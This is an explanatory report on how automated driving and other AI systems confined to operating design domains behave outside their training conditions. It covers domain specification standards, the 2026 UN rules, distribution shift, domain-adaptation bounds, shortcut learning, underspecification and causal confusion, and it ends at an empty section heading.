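# How AI systems built for restricted operating domains perform outside their training conditions

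## Restricted domains, training data and the question at issue

Many AI systems operate only within limits set by their makers. For road vehicles, engineers call these limits the operational design domain (ODD), or operating domain for short. It covers the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic for which they designed the driving system. A motorway feature, for example, may hold its lane and its distance for hours on a dry road with clear markings. Then roadworks close a lane, and a row of cones leads the traffic across the painted lines. In the preceding hours, the car never had to follow cones instead of paint. The question at issue is whether those hours still give any evidence about how the car will handle the cones.

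The question matters to anyone who has to approve such a system, insure it or ride in it, because most of the evidence of how it performs comes from familiar conditions. Similar questions arise in medicine, where a hospital may use a diagnostic model on patients unlike those in its training data, and in the game of Go, where a very strong program can face positions that no ordinary opponent would produce. Driving is the easiest case to study because manufacturers write down their operating domains and many of the failures become public.

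### Levels of automation and the parts of a driving system

The usual scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere a human could drive). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns features to levels by how they divide the work between person and machine. At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed together, while the driver supervises it throughout, watching the road and dealing with whatever the system cannot recognise. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within its operating domain. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise, but must respond when the system requests a takeover (the return of control to a human driver). If the trip cannot continue, a Level 4 system brings the car to a minimal risk condition (a stable stopped state) without needing anyone to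 respond. Only systems at Level 3 or above count as automated driving systems.

The levels classify features by their intended design, not by their skill or observed performance. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, because physical barriers keep other traffic out. SAE International points out that a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder job. For the car at the cones, the level mainly shows who has to notice the problem. Designers must build Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor and enforce their own limits, while at Level 2 the driver has that duty.

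The system works in stages. Sensors (cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Perception identifies objects and free space in these recordings, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering and braking. Cones can cause errors at any of these stages, and errors from different stages can look alike from the outside. For example, perception may mistake the cones for debris, prediction may miss that the next lane is about to merge, or planning may give the painted line priority over a correctly detected cone.

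In a modular system, engineers build these stages as separate components with fixed interfaces, so they can test and update one component without securing the whole system again. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an advantage for safety work. The drawback is in the interfaces. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that perception may score well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning, and that the planner may receive a summary that omits useful sensor information. Errors in early stages also carry over into later ones.

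An end-to-end system replaces this arrangement with training aimed at the final driving behaviour. In its narrowest form, a single network maps camera images to steering commands. Most recent designs keep more structure. The UniAD network, for instance, still detects and tracks objects, builds a map and predicts motion, but its designers organised all these tasks around the planning objective. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls this intermediate approach "modular end-to-end".

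The two labels have therefore become less informative about the systems on the road. Ullrich and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most deployed systems are still modular. But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reported that a foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data and reused for other tasks) controls Waymo's commercial driverless taxis, and that Waymo trains it end to end, as Tesla does. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the training signal passes through the entire model, but that the model still produces explicit objects and road elements. Waymo (2026) objects to "pure" end-to-end designs because it is hard to understand how they reach a decision. In the case of the cones, an engineer who can inspect the intermediate objects can at least find out whether the car detected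 them.

### Operating domain, training distribution and conditions actually met

Discussions of whether a system "works outside its domain" often confuse three sets of situations. The operating domain is the set of situations in which the manufacturer allows the system to run. The training distribution is the mix of situations from which the training data came, which depends on where the recording cars drove and what engineers added afterwards. The conditions the system actually meets depend on the weather, road crews and other drivers.

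*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes three nested regions: the world, the operating domain within it, and the part of that domain that the model has captured. The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the detector may never learn that sign if it appears in only a few training images. Such a sign is out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model, meaning that it is unlike the inputs in the training distribution. The model can also miss a particular sign that the data do cover, because engineers tune the training for the best overall score rather than for each sign.

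The rare European sign is arguably more troublesome than the Chinese one. A written limit excludes China, and a check of the car's position could enforce it. The rare sign falls within the written limits, so the detector is allowed to run and the specification requires no extra caution.

Training data can also extend beyond the operating domain. A company might record thousands of hours of driving in rain but allow its feature to engage only in dry conditions. SAE International observes that the choice of domain may reflect revenue potential and risk management as well as technical limits. A car that leaves its operating domain may therefore still be within its training distribution, and if it is, good performance there is not evidence that the system generalizes unusually well.

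Whether roadworks fall inside a car's operating domain depends on how the domain is worded. One example in the SAE document is a feature restricted to freeways in good repair and "not under construction", so roadworks cones lie outside its domain. In another example, a driverless Level 4 car meets unannounced construction inside its domain and cannot proceed. It then receives a new path through remote assistance, which is advice or permission from a person elsewhere who does not steer the car. The cones may be identical in both cases. Neither specification indicates how many scenes with cones the training data contained, which one would need to know to judge whether the car is generalising.

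### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Let *x* stand for the input, such as a camera image, and *y* for the correct answer, such as the type of object or the right action. The joint probability of the two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Each standard kind of shift changes one factor and holds the other fixed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the shifts this way, and the definitions apply unchanged to driving.

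In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Darkness does not change whether an image shows a pedestrian, so the correct rule from image to answer stays the same. But the model has learned only an approximation of this rule, fitted where the data were plentiful. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the same problem with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

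In a label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. People on foot are rare on an open motorway and common at roadworks, but they look the same in both places. Suppose a person and a roadside post are equally likely to produce a faint upright shape at a given distance. With 99 posts for every person in the training data, the correct estimate that the shape is a person is 1 percent. With four posts for every person, as might be the case at a work site, it is 20 percent. A model that still assumes the training proportion there will classify too many workers as posts. Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the arrival of a new class of object for which the model has no label.

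A concept shift changes P(y|x) but not P(x). If a model is trained where drivers may turn right at a red light and then used where the law forbids it, its inputs are much the same but the correct response is different. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) counts adaptation to each country's road rules, signs and driving culture among the main bottlenecks for wide deployment. In the extreme case, every correct answer flips, and a model with a perfect score on the old task scores zero on the new one. Skill learned from the old data alone could not prevent this. A human visitor who did not know the local rule would make the same mistake, so failures under concept shift are weak evidence that a system lacks a general grasp of driving.

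Real changes seldom fit one definition. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) formally separates the kinds of shift for an automatic emergency braking system, but the classification also depends on what the input *x* includes. For a network that receives the whole image, a row of cones at roadworks is mainly a covariate shift, because the cones are visible and the rule that traffic follows them has not changed. For a lane-keeping component that receives only the positions of the painted lines, the same roadworks are a concept shift, because the input looks normal but the correct path has changed. This shift cannot be detected from that input, so a stretch of road that is hard but manageable for the first design can be impossible for the second to handle.

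### Fit to familiar conditions, or a partial general skill

A general grasp of a situation would involve what researchers who study human operators call situational awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines this as perceiving what is around, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. This report uses her definition, though AI safety writers also use the phrase for a model's knowledge of itself and its own circumstances.

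Ullrich and colleagues use two scenes to show why comprehension is the difficult part. In one, there is a queue in the right-hand lane of a motorway. In the other, a school bus is waiting on a street where a school has just let out. The perception system detects a comparable stretch of free space ahead in both. The car can reasonably use that space on the motorway, but on the street children may step out from between the parked vehicles, and the permitted speed may be too high.

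On one view, a driving system learns only which outputs go with which inputs in the situations covered by its training data, so success in those situations is no reason to expect success in others. Guan and colleagues describe how errors can compound when a model is trained to imitate human drivers. A small error puts the car in a position that careful drivers rarely get into. The training data contain few examples of how to recover, so the next error tends to be larger, and the car can end up off its route or in a collision. Ullrich and colleagues add that early end-to-end systems were more sensitive to distribution shift than modular ones. They also point to automated cars in the United States that drove into wet concrete or failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. Developers can add a dedicated function for each such case, but a function that detects sirens doesn't help a car avoid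 wet concrete, and there is no limit to the number of rare cases.

The rival view is that the competence is a partial general skill, which grows with data and model size. Its best support comes from scaling studies. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo's researchers trained a family of models on about 500,000 hours of driving to predict how traffic would move and plan the car's path. Performance improved as a power law of the computing budget, so each doubling of compute brought roughly the same proportional gain. To make the best use of a growing budget, they had to increase model size 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites similar work by Naumann and colleagues, in which end-to-end driving improved by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the data. The gains also appeared in closed-loop tests, where the model's own actions determine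 its next input. *DriveVLA-W0* also cites a robotics study in which training with more varied surroundings and objects improved performance in settings that had no examples in the training data. This last result is the most relevant, though it concerns robots and not cars.

These curves may not predict how a system handles rare situations. A power law describes average performance over many scenes, so if cones appear in one scene out of ten thousand, the average can improve considerably without any improvement in how the system handles cones. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises a finding by Zheng and colleagues that adding rare scenarios to the training data helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. This finding could support scaling, or it could suggest that systems become competent only in the situations their training data cover. Waymo credits its progress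 partly to the same scaling laws that apply to language models, but its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that better AI alone is not enough to deploy self-driving cars safely at scale.

Both views are consistent with the finding that more data help, because a larger dataset also leaves fewer situations unfamiliar. They differ on situations missing from the data. If competence is only a fit to the training data, another million hours of driving on dry motorways should barely help a car handle traffic cones it has never encountered. If it is a partial general skill, those hours should help somewhat, a larger model should benefit more from them, and performance should decline gradually as the road becomes less like the training data.

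## How an operating domain is specified

Engineers specify an operating domain by choosing the attributes of the road and its surroundings that matter to the system, setting the permitted values for each, and stating which combinations they allow. Combinations need their own rules because two conditions that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A car may drive safely at 70 km/h on a dry motorway and at 40 km/h in the rain, but not at 70 km/h in the rain.

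### Attributes and their values

Khastgir (2020) drew up a list of attributes for the British Standards Institution, which published it as PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. The international standard that followed, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), keeps the same three main branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as the type of road, its lanes and markings, junctions, signs, tunnels and drawbridges, which open but do not change location. Environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow, fog, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself, including its speed.

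Each branch divides further. Khastgir lists roadworks among the temporary road structures and cones among the barriers that can mark the edge of the drivable area, and ISO adds temporary lane markings. A manufacturer can therefore use these terms to specify whether its car can follow a row of cones across the painted lines. But whoever writes the specification chooses the level of detail and may leave out attributes that seem irrelevant.

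Under ISO's rules, a specification that names a broad attribute covers everything that falls under it, so "rainfall" without a qualification includes a cloudburst. A short specification can therefore cover more than its writer intended. If the system can handle only light rain, the specification has to give the limit, which is 2.5 mm per hour in ISO's example. Similarly, a specification that names a zone covers everything inside it, apart from explicit exceptions.

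Khastgir suggests classing rain as light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and cloudburst above that. A rainfall limit must also specify the time and area over which rain is measured, because rain at the car can be much heavier than a radar average over a square kilometre. Day means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux, which leaves a very wide range of low light between them. Khastgir classifies snowfall by how far a person can see through it, but warns that this measure applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths.

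Manufacturers write these specifications, but so can others, such as a city council buying a driverless shuttle service. ISO distinguishes the operating domain from the "target operational domain", meaning the conditions in the place where the car will work. If it snows there, snow belongs to the target domain whether or not the manufacturer designed for it. ISO accepts that no specification will cover everything that can occur in the target domain, so it asks for objective boundaries and a fallback manoeuvre when the car reaches one.

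### Combinations and how quickly they multiply

Khastgir writes out one sample domain both as a checklist and as a set of sentences. The checklist permits motorways, but the sentences add an exception: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]." A checklist treats each attribute separately, so it cannot express a condition that links two of them.

Set notation makes the difference exact. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, starts from attributes A₁ to Aₙ, each with a set of possible values D₁ to Dₙ. All the conceivable combinations together form the product of these sets:

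OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The specification is a statement that is either true or false of each combination *c*. The operating domain is the subset for which it is true:

ODD = {c ∈ OD : Spec(c) is true}

The car is inside its domain whenever the current conditions meet the specification, assuming it can measure them. Shakeri argues that the standards are wrong to call their lists taxonomies of the ODD, because the lists describe every possible combination of conditions, whereas an ODD belongs to one vehicle and changes when its engineers change the sensors.

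Take a small motorway example, with road types borrowed from Shakeri and speeds from ISO:

| Attribute | Possible values | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway, regional, rural | Motorway |
| Light | Day, low light, night | Day, low light |
| Rain | None, light, moderate, heavy or worse | None, light |
| Speed | Up to 40 km/h, 40–70 km/h, above 70 km/h | Up to 40 km/h, 40–70 km/h |

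There are 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 combinations. The permitted values on their own allow 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Now add the rule that the car must not exceed 40 km/h in rain:

not (rain = light and speed = 40–70 km/h)

This removes two combinations, one by day and one in low light, and leaves six. No checklist can describe those six exactly, because a checklist that permits light rain and permits 40–70 km/h also permits them together.

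Four attributes are far too few to describe a real road. Suppose the engineers add twenty more, such as wind, surface, gradient and traffic density, each with three possible values, two of them permitted. The number of combinations grows to 108 × 3²⁰, or about 377 billion. The operating domain contains only 6 × 2²⁰ of these, or about 6.3 million, but testing each one for a minute on a single track running nonstop would still take about twelve years.

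Many of these combinations are rare and some are physically impossible, so nobody would test them all. Engineers can make sure that every pair of permitted values occurs in some test, which takes far fewer runs. These tests may miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as low sun, a wet surface and a steep descent. A single test of a combination also shows little about how the system handles it, because other road users can behave differently under the same conditions. ISO distinguishes the operating domain from a scenario, which also includes what other road users do and when. On the same dry motorway in daylight, a lorry might keep its lane or swerve to avoid a tyre.

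### Two narrow domains in production cars

Commercial operating domains can be very restrictive. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, worked only on mapped motorways, in daylight, without rain, at up to 95 km/h and with another vehicle ahead. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked only at up to 60 km/h, so it was mainly suited to congested traffic.

The speed limit affects how much distance a car needs to stop or hand over control, as well as the traffic in which the system is useful. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about two and a half times as much distance to stop from 95 km/h as from 60 km/h. A faster car must also foresee the edge of its domain from further away. If the driver has ten seconds to take over, a car at 95 km/h travels about 264 metres in that time.

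Both companies withdrew their systems in 2026. Press reports at the time mostly cited commercial reasons, namely high costs and modest demand. The narrow domains plausibly limited demand, since a feature that stops working at dusk or in a rain shower offers a buyer little. This is an inference about customers, and it doesn't show that either system drove badly inside its domain or that its engineers could not have widened that domain.

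### The operating domain in the UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted international rules for driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries take part through two separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers vehicles from cars to buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

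The June vote did not bring either text into force. The United Nations notified the members of the 1958 agreement of the draft regulation on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). If no more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect at once. The second text has to pass through national procedures. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text into domestic law, and must explain why in writing if it finds that it cannot. China has drafted more detailed national provisions based on the global text, its representative told the UN working group in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

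Khastgir, quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral and use-case agnostic". Manufacturers describe their own operating domains and must justify them in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Under the draft global text, the safety case must show how the manufacturer identified and reduced the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

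The rules also address untested combinations, though they do not set a number. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph that requires manufacturers to explain how they select scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries". Manufacturers must also give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then check whether the combined results of virtual, track and road tests are sufficient for the safety case. Foretellix sells testing software and so has an interest in coverage measures being required, but the quoted text does require them.

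Much depends on how "reasonable" is interpreted. A manufacturer that tested each of the six combinations in the motorway example once could claim complete coverage of the table, even though those tests would cover almost none of the manoeuvres that surrounding traffic could make. An assessor therefore has to judge the chosen measure as well as the score, and look closely at the domain's boundaries. ISO asks for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, including a check that the system does not engage where it should not.

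After approval, manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles. According to Sidley, they must investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the lessons to refine the hazard analysis. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than the definitive validation of the technology.

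### Conditions that nobody named

An operating domain consists of the conditions that people thought to list, but a trained model may depend on conditions they left out. Suppose a detector has come to rely on the reflective bands around traffic cones. If a contractor puts out plain cones, the detector fails, even though the road type, light, rain and speed are unchanged and still meet the specification.

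A specification cannot distinguish between two situations that agree on every attribute it lists, so it must admit both or exclude both. If the model can handle only one of them, the specification's writers can exclude both and lose some usable driving, or admit both and accept some failures. For example, using finer bands for rain or light will not separate plain traffic cones from reflective ones. That requires a new attribute, which will be added only if someone suspects that it matters.

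A specification that does not mention an attribute is usually taken to allow all of its values, which Shakeri calls the "permissive assumption". The opposite rule, forbidding a car to drive whenever a scene has a feature missing from its specification, would keep the car from ever driving, even though it sounds safer, because no specification can list every feature of a scene. Shakeri also allows for intermediate rules that restrict only some of the omitted attributes, but someone must still decide which ones.

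The concept of an ODD itself leaves out some conditions. In April 2026 WMG, the engineering group at Warwick where Khastgir works, proposed a change to the UN guidance on safety cases on the grounds that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). An ODD lists traffic density and the types of road user, but not how closely people follow or how abruptly they merge. Two motorways can therefore match on every listed attribute and still pose quite different problems for a planner. ISO would test such differences through scenarios, which helps only if the scenarios include the relevant behaviour.

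Regulators' definitions can make it harder to see the gap between what a system is designed to do and how well a particular car performs. UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, allow only an automated driving system to let the driver disengage, on the ground that such a system "by definition" can manage all situations reasonably expected in its operating domain. The name "automated driving system", like an SAE level, reflects only the intended design.

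A specification can be useful without matching the exact limits of a model. In *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, Gyllenhammar and colleagues use the operating domain to limit what the safety case has to prove, and give four general strategies for ensuring that the car stays inside it. The domain can be much smaller than the set of situations the model could handle. Suppose a model relies on reflective bands to detect traffic cones, and cones without bands appear only at roadworks. Excluding all roadworks also excludes those cones, even if nobody knows that the model relies on the bands.

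Some restrictions reduce the harm from errors whatever their cause. A lower speed gives the car and its driver more time to respond, whether the unnoticed object is a plain cone, a mattress or something the engineers didn't anticipate. Drive Pilot's requirement for a vehicle ahead probably helped in a similar way, since that vehicle had just driven through the same stretch of lane. The vehicle ahead may swerve at the last moment and reveal an obstacle too late, but this protection doesn't require engineers to list every possible obstacle.

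Manufacturers can also revise the list. ISO expects the domain to shrink as well as grow during development, and Waymo narrowed its own after a flood. Once engineers discover the problem with plain cones, they can add cone type as an attribute, exclude roadworks or retrain the detector. Because such fixes are possible, a conservative domain is a reasonable basis for deployment if failures are rare and mild enough to learn from.

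Monitoring is weakest for uncommon hidden features that occur throughout the domain, because excluding a named condition cannot remove them. If a fleet drives a million hours without a serious failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about three per million hours, on the usual statistical assumptions. But if a hidden feature was present for only a thousand of those hours, the limit for driving with that feature is about three per thousand hours. An excellent overall record could therefore leave open a risk a thousand times higher in conditions that the specification permits but nobody has thought to count separately.

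## Why success inside the training conditions does not guarantee success outside

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its average error on the training examples is low. Developers then check the model on held-out examples, which come from the same source but played no part in training. If it does well on these, statistical theory gives a bound on how much worse it is likely to do on further cases of the same kind. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that this bound does not hold when the new cases come from a different distribution. Even within the training distribution, the bound applies only to average error.

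### How an average hides rare cases

Suppose a driving model fails in 0.01 percent of ordinary scenes and in 20 percent of scenes with roadworks, and roadworks make up 0.1 percent of all scenes. Its overall failure rate is

0.999 × 0.01% + 0.001 × 20% ≈ 0.03%

Now suppose the road authority starts a repair programme, and roadworks rise to 1 percent of scenes:

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.21%

The model now fails seven times as often, although it handles each kind of scene as before. Only the distribution of inputs, P(x), has changed.

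Testing on a random sample may not give much warning. A sample of 10,000 scenes from before the repair programme would contain about ten with roadworks, and the model has an 11 percent chance of handling all ten correctly. Training may not correct the weakness either. If roadworks made up only 0.01 percent of the training scenes, they would add 0.002 percentage points to the average failure rate, while ordinary scenes would add 0.01. Halving the failures in ordinary scenes would then improve the average more than eliminating every failure at roadworks.

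Engineers can measure the failure rate separately for each condition and give rare conditions more weight in training, but both methods work only for conditions that they have identified and that occur often enough in the data.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

Learning theory offers a way to reason about conditions for which nobody has the correct answers yet. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a model *h* that answers yes or no, such as a detector that decides whether an image contains a worker. They compared its error in a source domain S, where it was trained, with its error in a target domain T, where someone wants to use it. Leaving aside the uncertainty from finite samples, their result is

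ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error ε_S(h) is the quantity that training reduces and ordinary testing measures.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two domains are for this class of models. Any two models from the class disagree with each other at some rate in each domain, and half the divergence is the largest gap between these two rates that any pair can produce. For example, if one pair disagrees on 1 percent of ordinary images and 31 percent of images from roadworks, and no other pair has a larger gap, half the divergence is 30 percentage points. Engineers can estimate the divergence from images without knowing the correct answers.

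The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint model, which is the model in the class with the smallest sum of errors in the two domains. If its error is 0.5 percent in each domain, λ is 1 percent.

The proof compares *h* with the best joint model, h\*. In the target domain, *h* can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the error of h\* plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source domain plus half the divergence. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of the errors of h\* in both domains.

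With a source error of 0.01 percent and the figures above, the upper bound on the true error at roadworks is about 31 percent. The errors in the two domains must add up to at least λ, so the true error at roadworks is at least about 1 percent. That range is too wide to be much use to an engineer.

The bound is usually even worse for a modern driving network. A large network can distinguish photographs of roadworks from those of ordinary road almost perfectly. The class therefore contains pairs of models that agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and disagree on nearly every photograph of roadworks. Half the divergence is then close to 100 percentage points, so the bound does not rule out a model that is wrong on every photograph of roadworks.

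Finite samples add another term to the bound, and this term grows with the complexity of the class. Ben-David and colleagues measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million, a modest figure for a modern network, and ten million unlabelled images from each domain, this term alone is about 7, or 700 percent. The bound also assumes that the test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a car's steering partly determines what its cameras record next.

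λ remains a difficulty because measuring it requires correct answers from the target domain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that reducing the divergence may not help if no model in the class does well in both domains. Some training methods reduce the divergence by making a network's internal features alike in the two domains, but *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that the features from one such method had a much higher λ than those of an ordinary pretrained network. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to avoid λ by using the error that the correct rule for one domain makes in the other, but that error also depends on the correct answers in the target domain.

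Despite these limits, λ helps to separate two reasons for failure. No model in the class can have a combined error below λ, so a model with a very low source error must have a target error of almost λ or more. Suppose that right turns at a red light come up in 2 percent of scenes in two countries, that only one country allows them, and that the images do not reveal the country. Then λ is at least 2 percent, and a model that is perfect at home will be wrong in at least 2 percent of scenes abroad. This failure comes from a conflict between the correct answers, not from unfamiliar images. When one rule would work in both places, λ can be near zero, and success abroad depends on whether training finds that rule.

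### Shortcuts

A model may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, which is 50 percent for two equally common classes.

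At least three rules fitted the training pictures perfectly: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also fitted the held-out pictures, so testing on them could not have revealed which rule the network was using. The network's design also mattered, because it had a separate connection for each position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have used position as a shortcut.

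Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Identifying the hospital therefore improved the model's predictions on scans from the original hospitals, which raised its score in ordinary testing.

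A driving model could learn a similar shortcut at roadworks. Most cars that reach a row of cones are following cars that have already slowed down. A model that slows because the traffic ahead slows will do well in nearly all recorded scenes, but may fail on an empty road at night. A larger dataset of the same kind would mostly add more scenes with traffic ahead, which is why Geirhos and colleagues doubt that scaling up a dataset is enough to remove shortcuts. Deliberately collecting a few scenes in which the car reaches the cones alone could help more.

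*Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) still describes shortcuts as ubiquitous among the failures of neural networks. It proposes looking for signs of them in a network's topology, roughly the shape of the connections between its units, but this is a research plan and not yet an established remedy. Neither this proposal nor the experiment with stars and moons can show how often current driving models rely on shortcuts.

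### Underspecification

A dataset can also fit several rules, so the same training procedure could return many models that are equally accurate on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such a procedure underspecified.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same data and settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters. On ordinary test images, the copies were almost equally accurate, with an average of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The correlation between the two scores was weak and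 could have been zero, so a copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of how it would do on pixelated ones.

The drop in the average shows that pixelated images are hard for this design. The spread between copies is a separate problem. If the training data had forced every copy to learn the same wrong rule, they should all have failed in much the same way. They failed differently, so part of their behaviour on unfamiliar images came from choices that nobody made deliberately.

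D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with a larger model, pretrained on a much bigger dataset. Its average accuracy was 86.2 percent on ordinary images and 55.5 percent on pixelated ones. The standard deviation across copies was 0.8 points on pixelated images, about nine times that on ordinary images. Scale made the model much more accurate on images unlike the training data, but had a mixed effect on the spread. The standard deviation was smaller than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but larger on images with altered contrast (1.9 points against 0.8). The copies still differed in ways that the ordinary test could not detect. ResNet-50 dates from 2016 and the larger model from 2019, and today's foundation models are much larger, so these figures do not indicate how much spread to expect now.

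The researchers found a similar effect in a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from that type of camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller number alone did not explain the difference.

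A car maker's software update can change how a perception model behaves outside its training conditions. Suppose engineers retrain the model on nearly the same data and it gets the same score on the usual tests. The new version may not cope with cones in heavy spray, even if the old one did. Engineers can't assume that the old version's good road record applies to the new one, so they would have to repeat any tests outside the training conditions after each retraining.

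### Causal confusion in models that imitate drivers

Many driving models learn by imitation. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict what a human driver did from what the sensors recorded at that moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a shortcut to which this method is especially prone. If the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the model can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. Once the model is driving, however, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so it can't indicate when to start braking.

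The driver's previous action can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose the data contain ten steps per second, and the driver starts or stops braking once every 20 seconds. A model that repeats the previous action will be right in 199 of every 200 steps, or 99.5 percent of the time. It will be wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking. If this model takes over while the car is not braking, it will never brake.

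De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared two driving models in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The models had the same design, but one also received the car's recent path. That model predicted held-out human driving better, with an error score of 0.83 against 0.99, but drove worse, with 2.9 interventions against 1.3 and 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The results varied widely between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in a more controlled test with the video game Pong. When they displayed the previous action as a number on the screen, the model predicted the expert's moves better but scored fewer points.

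Removing the history of a car's movement is not a general solution, because a driver also needs it to judge speed. De Haan and colleagues trained one model that could work with any subset of its inputs. They then looked for the subset that mattered by letting the model act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticised these experiments as simplified, because De Haan's team had added the misleading input themselves. It dealt instead with the tendency to copy the previous action, using only recorded data.

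Later methods made progress on particular tasks. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varied the starting conditions to find misleading inputs and hide them from the model. On two simple control tasks, this model performed nearly as well as one whose misleading inputs researchers had removed by hand. *GABRIL* (2025) directed a model towards the relevant parts of the image using recordings of where people looked, but still described causal confusion as a common problem.

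### How small imitation errors compound

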